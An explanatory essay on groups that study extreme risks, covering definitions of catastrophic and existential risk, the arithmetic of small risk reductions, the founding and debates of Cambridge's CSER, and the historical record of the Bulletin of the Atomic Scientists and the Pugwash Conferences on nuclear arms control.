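# Expert groups on extreme technological and environmental risks: why they are founded, what earlier ones achieved, and how much they can lower the chance of catastrophe

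## What do expert groups on extreme risks study, and what forms do they take?

Expert groups on extreme risks assess, or try to lower, the chance of events that could kill a large share of humanity or cause human extinction. They usually study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI) and extreme climate change. Some are permanent institutes with their own staff, while others meet for a few months to answer one question and then disband.

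One of the oldest of these groups grew out of a meeting held the day after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard and other scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the atomic bomb, met to discuss how to explain to the public what science now meant for humanity. By September they had founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to UChicago News. It started as a mimeographed newsletter and is now a magazine and website, best known for the Doomsday Clock, whose hands the Bulletin sets closer to midnight when it judges the world to be closer to catastrophe. Its *About us* page lists its three areas as nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies.

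The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012. According to CSER's *About us* page, its researchers work on biological risks, environmental risks, AI and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. Unlike the Bulletin, which writes for the public, CSER works mostly with other researchers, officials and companies. Rees has said that CSER would have justified its existence if it cut the probability of catastrophe by one part in a million.

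### Catastrophic and existential risks

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a significant fraction of all people or does comparable harm worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) give close variants of these as the common definitions, but warn that usage varies. The literature on these risks now grows by about 150 documents a year.

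The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 shows the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one. It killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, but humanity recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe. Whether it was a global one depends on the threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives two. The pandemic easily passed the first, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, but fell well short of the second, the deaths of a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today).

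The lower threshold would seem to include common diseases. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that assessed these risks for the US government, points out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet nobody lists either as a global catastrophe. The people who drew up the definition evidently had sudden, new events in mind, so it is an awkward fit for slow harm such as that from climate change.

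Definitions of existential risk differ in what they count besides human extinction. The U.S. Code defines it only as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Even this is open to dispute, because some researchers treat a fall below 5,000 survivors as extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader definition, which most of the field has adopted. It also covers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Greaves acknowledges a drawback of the broad definition, which is that someone living just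 after such a takeover could not know whether it would last, and so could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened.

The reason for keeping two terms comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a larger gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He saw the larger gap between the two wars, because the last 1% of deaths would also rule out everyone who might have lived afterwards. A reader who rejects that view will still want to prevent both wars, but may rank the hazards differently.

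The ranking matters because the two kinds of risk have different leading causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review treats nuclear war as a clear global catastrophic risk. One team of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocks the sun, while another team expects less smoke and milder effects. Yet ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it unlikely that such a war would directly cause extinction, and very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of extinction. Loss of control over an AI system that can outthink and outplan people has the most direct link to extinction, but it is also among the most disputed scenarios. Groups concerned mainly with extinction will therefore tend to focus on AI and engineered organisms, while those concerned with mass death have more reason to work on a wider range of risks.

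Different bodies list different risks. The U.S. Code lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* lists five, including asteroids. The Bulletin leaves out natural hazards because it believes humans can control what they have created.

### The arithmetic of a small reduction

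Bostrom takes the probability of a catastrophe to mean the confidence that a reasonable observer should have in it on present evidence. Probability rarely means a frequency in this field, since most of the events studied have never happened. In Bostrom's sense, an empty cave is still unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and said they relied heavily on subjective judgement. The examples below use 10% only for convenience.

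An absolute reduction is the amount subtracted from a probability, and a relative reduction is the share removed. A fall from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of a tenth. Rees's "one part in a million" could mean either. If the risk starts at 10%, an absolute reduction of that size lowers it to 9.9999%, while a relative reduction lowers it only to 9.99999%, a tenth as much. Thorstad (2023) notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's well-known calculations about tiny reductions make sense only if the reductions are absolute.

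Small absolute changes are easier to express in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000, so a fall from 10% to 9.99% is one basis point. An absolute reduction of one in a million is a hundredth of a basis point.

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at least once over many such stretches. If the risk in each period is *r* and there are *N* periods, then

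cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If the risk is 10% per century, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65.1%. If a heroic effort cut the risk in the first century to 9% and left the other nine unchanged, the cumulative risk would fall only to 64.7%. Thorstad therefore argues for stating reductions per period, since people alive today have much more influence over their own century than over distant ones. The gap between per-century and cumulative risk becomes extreme over very long spans. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, a constant risk per century would have to be below two in a million. That threshold depends heavily on the risk staying constant. Readers of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a blog version of Thorstad's argument, objected that a few dangerous centuries followed by a long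 safe period would give quite different results.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by an absolute one in a million saves 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people living now.

The last term, counterfactual effect, means the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. If a risk falls from 10% to 9% after a group starts work, but would have fallen to 9.4% anyway, the group's counterfactual effect is 0.4 percentage points rather than 1. Groups have more reason to overlook this term than the others when they describe their own work.

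### Four forms of group

Expert groups take four forms, which differ in who pays them, who listens to them and what power they have.

| Form | Who pays | Who listens | What power it has | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | Donors, charities and research funders | Academics, and any officials or companies that ask | None beyond its reputation | CSER |
| Scientists' watchdog or conference | Foundations and supporters | The public, other scientists, sometimes diplomats | Publicity and private contacts | The Bulletin; the Pugwash Conferences |
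| Commissioned panel on one experiment or technology | Usually the institution that wants the answer | The same institution | Its verdict can stop a project or clear it | Safety reviews of particle colliders |
| Official assessment body | Governments | Ministers and legislators | A formal mandate, and readers who must receive its findings | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |

The founders of CSER said openly that they wanted to use a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of the reputation built by its science, to work on humanity's long-term future. CSER reports that governments on three continents, technology companies and the United Nations have sought its expertise. A university centre's reputation can lead such bodies to consult it, but they are not obliged to act on its advice.

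Groups that warn about extreme risks have to choose an audience. *A Brief History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes how the atomic scientists divided the work. The Federation of Atomic Scientists settled in Washington to be near decision-makers, while the Bulletin stayed in Chicago and addressed the public, because its founders thought public pressure would move politicians. The Pugwash Conferences, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started in 1957, opened communication between the two sides of the Cold War. Funding also constrains these groups, though less visibly. The Bulletin is an independent nonprofit, and the MacArthur Foundation's *75 Years Later, Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Continues Expanding Reach* presents it as one of the foundation's grantees.

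A commissioned panel has the narrowest task and, for a short time, perhaps the most direct influence, because the institution that commissioned it can call off the experiment. That institution may also badly want to go ahead, so the standard of acceptable risk matters. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines one candidate, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid impact, about one in a billion per year. For 8 billion people, that is eight expected deaths a year, before counting future generations. The paper objects that a danger nobody can avoid is no reason to accept another that a laboratory could easily avoid.

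Unlike the other groups, official bodies have readers who cannot decline their reports. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send an assessment of global catastrophic risk to named committees of Congress, first within a year of December 2022 and then every ten years. RAND's assessment, which the department requested to meet the law's initial requirements, was published in 2024, after the first deadline.

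Groups do not always fit one form. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) is an official body, but the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, an outside organisation, paid for the literature review and survey behind UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023). The people who work in these groups and the people who assess them also overlap. Beard worked at CSER and Bronson ran the Bulletin when they wrote their joint history, so its more generous judgements of what such groups have achieved need checking against other evidence.

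### Five routes to a lower probability

If these groups' work lowers the chance of a catastrophe, it must do so through some combination of five routes, because none of the groups commands an army or manufactures vaccines.

The first is *finding a hazard* that nobody had noticed or taken seriously. Beard and Bronson recount that in the early 1980s some scientists came to think the worst effect of nuclear war might be soot from burning cities, which would block sunlight and ruin harvests. In 2024 a group of leading biologists warned against creating "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life. Immune systems might therefore fail to stop them.

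*Settling whether a hazard is real* is a separate task, which may confirm the hazard or rule it out. Scientists working on the first nuclear tests wondered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and soon dismissed the idea. The soot hypothesis, which became known as nuclear winter, has been modelled for four decades, and research teams still disagree about how severe the effect would be. Ruling out a hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, as checking the cave would, and frees people to work on something else, although it doesn't in itself make the world safer.

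*Designing a remedy* means producing something others could adopt, such as a treaty provision, a laboratory rule or a stockpile plan. The Pugwash Conferences did background work of this kind for arms control treaties. *Persuading those who can act* may mean briefing them privately or campaigning in the newspapers, and the two can conflict. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote about nuclear winter in a popular Sunday magazine before the scientific paper was published, and this caused more controversy than the modelling did.

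*Training people* is the slowest route and the hardest to trace. A researcher who learns the subject at a university centre may do any of the other four jobs elsewhere ten years later, and the centre may never hear of it. CSER counts the growth of a research community among its main results.

Most of these routes lower a risk only in combination, because a hazard that has been found and confirmed is no less dangerous until someone acts. The effects of the steps therefore multiply. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe this century, and a remedy would remove a tenth of that risk, or ten basis points. If a group's briefings raise the chance that governments adopt the remedy from 50% to 50.1%, the briefings lower the chance of catastrophe by a thousandth of ten basis points, or one in a million.

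## Why was a separate centre thought necessary?

Cambridge already had researchers on disease, climate and computing when Price, Rees and Tallinn proposed CSER. The founders therefore had to explain what a new centre could do that those researchers could not. They had their arguments ready by 2012, but finding money and a secure place in the university has taken more than a decade.

### How CSER came about

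The idea for the centre came out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn, who was sharing the cab, said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn has said he isn't always that pessimistic. Price was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, who had published a book on catastrophic risks in 2003. Price thought he could be a catalyst between the two men, and introduced them.

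In June 2012 the three issued a statement as the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) quotes them as saying that the seriousness of the risks was difficult to assess, and that this was itself a cause for concern. On 25 November the University of Cambridge announced the proposed centre under its present name, with the launch planned for the following year. The project did not yet have premises or long-term funding. In September 2013 The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* still described CSER as a loose coalition of scholars, and Rees called it "embryonic", but it had an impressive list of advisers, including Hawking and the former government chief scientist Robert May.

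Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and grant writing. A humanities research centre at Cambridge agreed to host the project. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, lent it Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh part-time as acting manager. In January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", led by Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The bid passed two rounds, and the organisers hoped to hire a full team in spring 2014 if it succeeded. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, nearly three years after the announcement.

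Since then CSER has relied heavily on donors and foundations. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a project on managing extreme technological risk. A $1 million grant, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, allowed CSER to offer its next director a five-year post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. That year CSER joined Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres that study AI.

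Connelly left for a job at Columbia University before completing five years, and CSER advertised for a successor on a one-year contract. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) made a permanent directorship conditional on the success of a new master's course in global risk and resilience. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and AI, became director in March 2025 and still held the post in 2026.

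The most durable support so far comes from the software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg, who gave several million dollars to endow the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University", which suggests that the centre's long-term future was not yet secure.

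### What the founders wanted

Price summarised the aim as shifting "some probability from the bad side to the good". The founders' more immediate goals were to separate serious risks from fanciful ones and to make the serious ones respectable subjects for research.

Rees's main reason for a separate centre was the need to sort real risks from science fiction. He told the World Economic Forum, in an interview published as *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, that CSER would bring scientists together to do this and to draw up a register of new risks. In Scientific American's 2015 interview, *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, he said that some AI researchers expected human-level machines before the middle of the century, while others thought the prospect very remote and wanted to concentrate on military drones. He hoped CSER would "help forge a firmer consensus about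 which risks are most real" and put those risks on the agenda. He made his one-in-a-million remark in the same interview.

A firmer consensus might be that some of these risks are negligible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has little incentive to reach that conclusion, so Rees's aim depends on its researchers being willing to dismiss some of the risks they study.

Price cared more about respectability, and thought one of the world's oldest scientific universities could give the subject the standing it lacked. The field was small. Bostrom told io9 in 2012 that the Cambridge project, if it succeeded, might increase humanity's total effort on securing its long-term future by a fifth.

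The founders chose to concentrate on technology. Price at first defined existential risks, roughly, as catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault", a narrower definition than most of the field now uses. He said he left out asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had studied them comparatively well and because they were arguably smaller dangers.

### The arguments for a dedicated centre

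Rees often repeats a maxim he credits to the statistician Nate Silver, that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. People judge how likely something is partly by whether they remember it happening, so they tend to underrate a hazard that a new technology has just created. In an example Rees borrows from Silver, hardly anyone before September 2001 had thought about terrorists flying airliners into buildings, so nobody recognised the warning when a student behaved suspiciously at a flying school.

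The maxim is right, but it only removes a bad reason for dismissing a hazard and doesn't show that the hazard is likely. In *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity?* (2021), Rees applies it to Covid-19, which caught even rich countries unprepared. The example doesn't fit very well, because pandemics were already familiar. Governments did too little to prepare even though they knew about the influenza of 1918 and The Independent's 2013 article on CSER had included pandemics in its list of scenarios.

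Economists have a better explanation for that kind of failure, which is that safety from a global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. Britain has under 1% of the world's population, so fewer than 80 of the 8,000 lives that a one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves in expectation would be British. If the British government bore the whole cost, more than 99% of the benefit would go to foreigners. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that markets, electorates and short-term politics all undersupply this protection. Future people, who may have the most to lose, cannot vote or buy anything.

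This argument supports public spending and treaties better than it supports a new research group. More knowledge also does not always help. Rees himself points out that politicians have struggled to prioritise climate change even though the science is well established. And CSER depends largely on voluntary gifts, which, on this theory, will always fall short.

Gaps between disciplines are a more direct reason for a research centre. Price met a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria and found the danger from AI far-fetched, but admitted having no expertise in AI. A funder who can afford to address only one of these hazards has to compare them, which neither zoologists nor programmers are trained to do. Other risks arise because systems depend on one another. David Spiegelhalter, an expert on risk at Cambridge, gave the example of food supply, which depends on power, transport and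 banking. He reckoned that a modern country, which no longer keeps stockpiles, would run out of food about 48 hours after a serious disruption.

CSER also works on methods that apply to several hazards, which a physics or biology department would have little reason to develop. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study written for the 2021 national assessment of British research, describes one of them, structured expert elicitation. Researchers question experts where data are too thin for a forecast, using procedures meant to control for the experts' biases. The case study also cites the philosopher Adrian Currie, who argued at CSER that most traditional sciences reward the wrong kind of work for this subject, which needs more creativity. Since Cambridge wrote the case study to promote its own research, it is better evidence of what CSER tried to do than of how well it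 worked.

Rees also thinks that the people who develop a technology should not be the only judges of its safety. Developers know the most about their technology, but they also have the most to gain from going ahead. In the 1970s molecular biologists wrote guidelines for their own experiments. Rees thinks this would be harder now, because the field is more global, more competitive and under more commercial pressure.

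AI companies' interests could lead them to overstate the dangers of AI as well as understate them, since developers themselves now warn of disaster. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes a warning from the AI company Anthropic seriously but says it should not be used as an excuse to entrench American laboratories. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Either way, outsiders need someone without a stake to check what the companies say. Such people are harder to find than one might expect. Tallinn, whose donation started CSER, was also an early investor in Anthropic. That is no evidence that the investment has influenced CSER's research, but a centre that offers itself as an independent judge should expect questions about it.

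The last argument is that humanity may not get a second chance. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash, but nobody could study human extinction afterwards. In *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks* (2013), Rees writes of disasters for which "even once would be too often". He adds that people have lived with human-made threats too briefly to take much comfort from having survived so far. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, but the public learned this only later.

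This is a good reason to think ahead, although some hazards do give warnings short of catastrophe. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions nuclear false alarms caused by a training tape in the wrong computer and by flocks of geese. The argument applies in full only to hazards without such near misses, and for those the centre also lacks experience against which to check its advice. Tallinn compares work on these risks to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though an accident is unlikely and the belt occasionally makes things worse. Accident statistics show that seat belts help on balance, but CSER has no similar evidence about its advice.

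### "Terminator studies"

Much of the press treated the 2012 announcement as a joke. Fox News reported that Cambridge was to open a centre for "Terminator studies", after the films in which machines fight humans. Its article listed four threats, including climate change and nuclear war, but began with the robots. Another headline presented Tallinn's remark about his own pessimistic moments as a general claim that robots were more likely than cancer to kill you.

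Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, collected these headlines in the Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. He argued that people dismiss a message as silly because of surface features, such as sounding absurd, having no practical use, coming from people of low status or being politically unacceptable. This habit filters out a lot of nonsense, but it relies on past experience and so works badly for unprecedented dangers. Sandberg saw no easy way around the problem. He thought that describing the work as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would stop newspapers from mocking it but would also fail to interest funders.

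Price argued in the original announcement that if some of the risks are real, a reputation that keeps serious researchers away from them is an additional danger. That is a reasonable reply to mockery, but anyone with a strange idea could say the same. Sandberg addressed this problem by noting that most people would pay for better observations if astronomers disagreed about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth, but hardly anyone would pay for a study of the risk from summoning demons. He proposed that the effort spent on checking a claim should rise with its prior probability, its importance if true, and the work that an answer would save later.

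A comment under the post roughly estimates how many arguments it takes to rule out a hazard. Suppose each argument that a hazard is harmless has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the arguments are independent. The chance that all of them are wrong is one in a billion with three arguments and one in a trillion with four. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 7 billion a year, or about one expected death, therefore takes three or four such arguments. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because arguments about the same technology often share assumptions.

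### Pinker's case against, and the replies

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more serious case in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He names CSER among the institutes that "techno-philanthropists" have paid to discover new threats. He regards climate change and nuclear war as real and unsolved, and wants people to treat them as problems with known remedies, such as carbon pricing and taking nuclear forces off alert. He argues that listing them beside exotic scenarios of tiny or unknown probability makes them seem less urgent.

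Specialists already study asteroid impacts and nuclear war, so it is fair to ask what grouping them under one label adds. Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from its orbit, while a nuclear war depends on the decisions of a few governments, so expertise in one is almost no help in understanding the other. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of CSER's funders, argues that global risks "will not emerge in isolation" and that someone should study them as a class. This is persuasive for hazards that can trigger one another, as a war might cause a famine, but it does little to justify including asteroid impacts.

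A newer institute avoids the problem of explaining what different hazards have in common by studying only one. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026, shortly after winning a Fields Medal. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) reports that Tsimerman concedes a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematicians could, but thinks the problem needs everyone's help. Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel because he did not know how worried to be, much as Price had helped to found CSER without sharing Tallinn's pessimism. Because the institute covers only AI, it cannot tell a funder whether money should go to AI or to another hazard, such as volcanoes.

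Pinker also argues that people's resources, brainpower and capacity for anxiety are limited. Rees more or less agrees, but thinks people waste them on plane crashes, carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation. He even thinks some people worry too much about asteroids. The two men disagree mainly about which worries to drop, and Pinker would start with AI. He argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would not be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Rees's worry about competition and commercial pressure is a direct answer to this claim about how developers behave.

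False alarms can also do harm. Pinker cites the imaginary "missile gap", which fed the arms race of the 1960s, and the fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons, which was used to justify the 2003 invasion. But in both cases governments acted on claims that needed more independent scrutiny, which is one of the things CSER's founders wanted to provide. The millennium bug supports his argument better. The world spent about $100 billion correcting software before 2000, yet many countries and small businesses that had done nothing had no trouble either. Some of them may have been using programs that others had already fixed, but their experience still makes it harder to claim that the corrections prevented a disaster.

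Pinker's greatest fear is fatalism. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century also agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey links the two attitudes but cannot show that warnings cause the second, since gloomy people may hold both. Rees rejects fatalism and says that much can be done about pandemics, for instance by telling farmers in Vietnam whom to contact when their livestock catch an unfamiliar disease. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) answered Pinker that people who do not recognise a danger will never find the will to prevent it. But Rees has sometimes made it hard to be hopeful. His 2003 book gave civilisation about a 50% chance of getting through the century without a severe setback, and he told io9 in 2012 that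 the odds were about the same.

In 2017 Rees and Pinker bet $400 for charity on their disagreement. According to Ridley (2024), Rees predicted that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Covid-19 then killed millions, but there was no agreement on whether it had come from a laboratory. The two men eventually used a forecasting website's criterion and deadline to settle the bet, and Pinker won. In *Betting men* (2024), Pinker accepted that his win left the scientific question open.

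## What did earlier groups of scientists achieve on nuclear weapons and biology?

CSER is too young for its long-term effects to be well known, but scientists have been organising against extreme risks since 1945. Historians have had decades to study the groups that worked on nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, sometimes with access to government files. There is a good case that several of these groups changed what governments or laboratories did. It is usually much less clear whether the same changes would have happened without them.

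### The Doomsday Clock

The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew the Doomsday Clock for the Bulletin's cover in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor first moved them in 1949, to three minutes, after the first Soviet nuclear test. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the Clock every year, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026). On 27 January 2026 the board moved it forward four seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons.

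A committee sets the Clock by judging how much danger the world is in and whether governments are doing anything about it. The minutes do not correspond to a probability. Settings from different periods cannot safely be compared, because the Bulletin formally added climate change to the threats it considers in 2007 and disruptive technologies later. The 2026 setting is closer to midnight than the two minutes of 1953, but the 1953 setting was based on nuclear weapons alone.

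The people who set the Clock also know only what is public at the time. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use nuclear weapons in response to what he took for an attack, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, overruled him. Hardly anyone outside the Soviet navy knew about this until 2002, and the Clock's hands did not move during the crisis. (Beard and Bronson misdate the incident to 1963.)

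The Clock has reached officials. In April 2026, Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, cited its new setting to delegates in New York to support her view that nuclear risk is at its highest (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). But she already held that view. To show that the Clock had lowered the risk, we would need an example of a government that changed its nuclear policy because of it, and there is no well-known one.

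### How Pugwash worked

The Pugwash Conferences grew out of alarm about fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than expected and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew got radiation sickness, and one man died. Bertrand Russell drafted a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger, and sent it to Albert Einstein, who signed it before he died. In Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Joseph Rotblat recalls that Russell was still waiting for Einstein's answer when the captain of his flight to Paris announced Einstein's death.

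In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. They came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They talked in private, then published a statement of their findings. Diplomats call such unofficial talks "Track II". In 1967, Rotblat described Pugwash as a channel through which ideas "could be ventilated before they were taken up officially".

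Pugwash was only partly independent of governments. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and closely watched its delegation, while some American members stayed in close touch with the White House. These government ties probably made Pugwash more useful, since talking to someone without access to a government is unlikely to change its policy. They also exposed the group to the charge of being a Communist front.

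Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, explain why Pugwash's influence is hard to establish. Many of the relevant government papers remain classified, and informal conversations leave few records. Much of the early history came from Rotblat and others close to the group. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, and politicians including Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev have acknowledged the group's work, but such praise is weak evidence of influence because politicians lose nothing by giving it.

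### The test ban of 1963

The achievement most often credited to Pugwash is the Partial Test Ban Treaty. By the early 1960s, the main technical obstacle to a ban was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would be spies. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, British scientists suggested reducing the need for visits by using sealed, automatic seismic stations that would record tremors without a foreign crew.

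Within months, the leaders of both governments were discussing the idea. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962 proposing a few such stations on Soviet soil. Kennedy agreed in his reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the Pugwash conference had produced "some interesting suggestions" which deserved intensive development. But he said his scientists thought far more than two or three stations would be needed in the earthquake zones. On 7 January Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's wishes about where to put two of the stations, according to a note in Kennedy's published papers, but the two sides still disagreed about inspections.

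They never settled that disagreement. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but let underground testing continue. So the clearest documentary evidence of Pugwash's role in the negotiations concerns a proposal on underground testing, the part of the ban that failed.

Governments had also been working on how to detect nuclear tests. In 1958 Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev sponsored an official conference of experts in Geneva, which spent the summer comparing methods from air sampling to seismology, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Declassified American files in another of the Archive's collections show that officials worried about world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, all of which would have existed without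 Pugwash.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, who has spent much of his career on arms control, thinks public feeling made the difference. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), he argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. His first example is the test ban, which he traces back to the 1954 explosion. On this view, scientists helped partly by telling the public about fallout, which many of them did outside Pugwash.

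Some of those who negotiated the treaty gave Pugwash direct credit. Drawing on a review by the historian Paul Rubinson, Karnofsky (2019) finds their testimony fairly persuasive in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. The testimony deserves some weight, since the negotiators knew things that the files may not contain. But there would probably have been a partial ban without Pugwash, perhaps somewhat later.

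### Missile defence: the best archival evidence

The case is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build defences that could protect their whole territory from nuclear missiles. Each could defend two sites, and from 1974 only one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Many Soviet scientists at first thought it perverse to give up missile defences, but American scientists made two arguments for doing so. First, the cheapest way to counter a missile shield is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, so shields would speed up the arms race. Second, if both sides had shields, each would do better in a crisis by striking first, because a shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had already been hit. Each side would also know that the other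 had the same temptation.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that these ideas reached the Soviet leadership largely through Pugwash and the smaller meetings that grew out of it. His evidence was unusually good because he had gained access in Moscow to archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. Rani later tested his argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

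The evidence that Americans changed Soviet minds is strong. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of limiting missile defence in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after credited those meetings with the change, though they may have been inclined to do so because their side had won the argument. Soviet scientists could also have read the case against missile defence in American journals, and a few people in the Soviet Union who never went to Pugwash were also persuaded. But the journals discussed American interests, while colleagues whom the Soviet scientists had come to trust could explain why a limit would be good for the Soviet Union too.

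The next step, from the scientists to the leadership, is less well documented. Some of the scientists had connections to Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, but there is hardly any record of them making the case directly. Political leaders did notice a 1967 conference at which a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a military official from the same delegation argued against them. In Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), Evangelista lists a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group among the documents he found most valuable. The head of the group was trying to justify continued government support, so he had reason to overstate what it had achieved.

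The last question is whether the leaders would have signed without the scientists' arguments. They badly wanted an arms control agreement. If their technical advisers had already told them that missile defence would never work, they would lose almost nothing by giving it up, and the scientists' arguments about stability would have been unnecessary. If the leaders still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, they needed a reason to abandon it, and the scientists had supplied one. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely.

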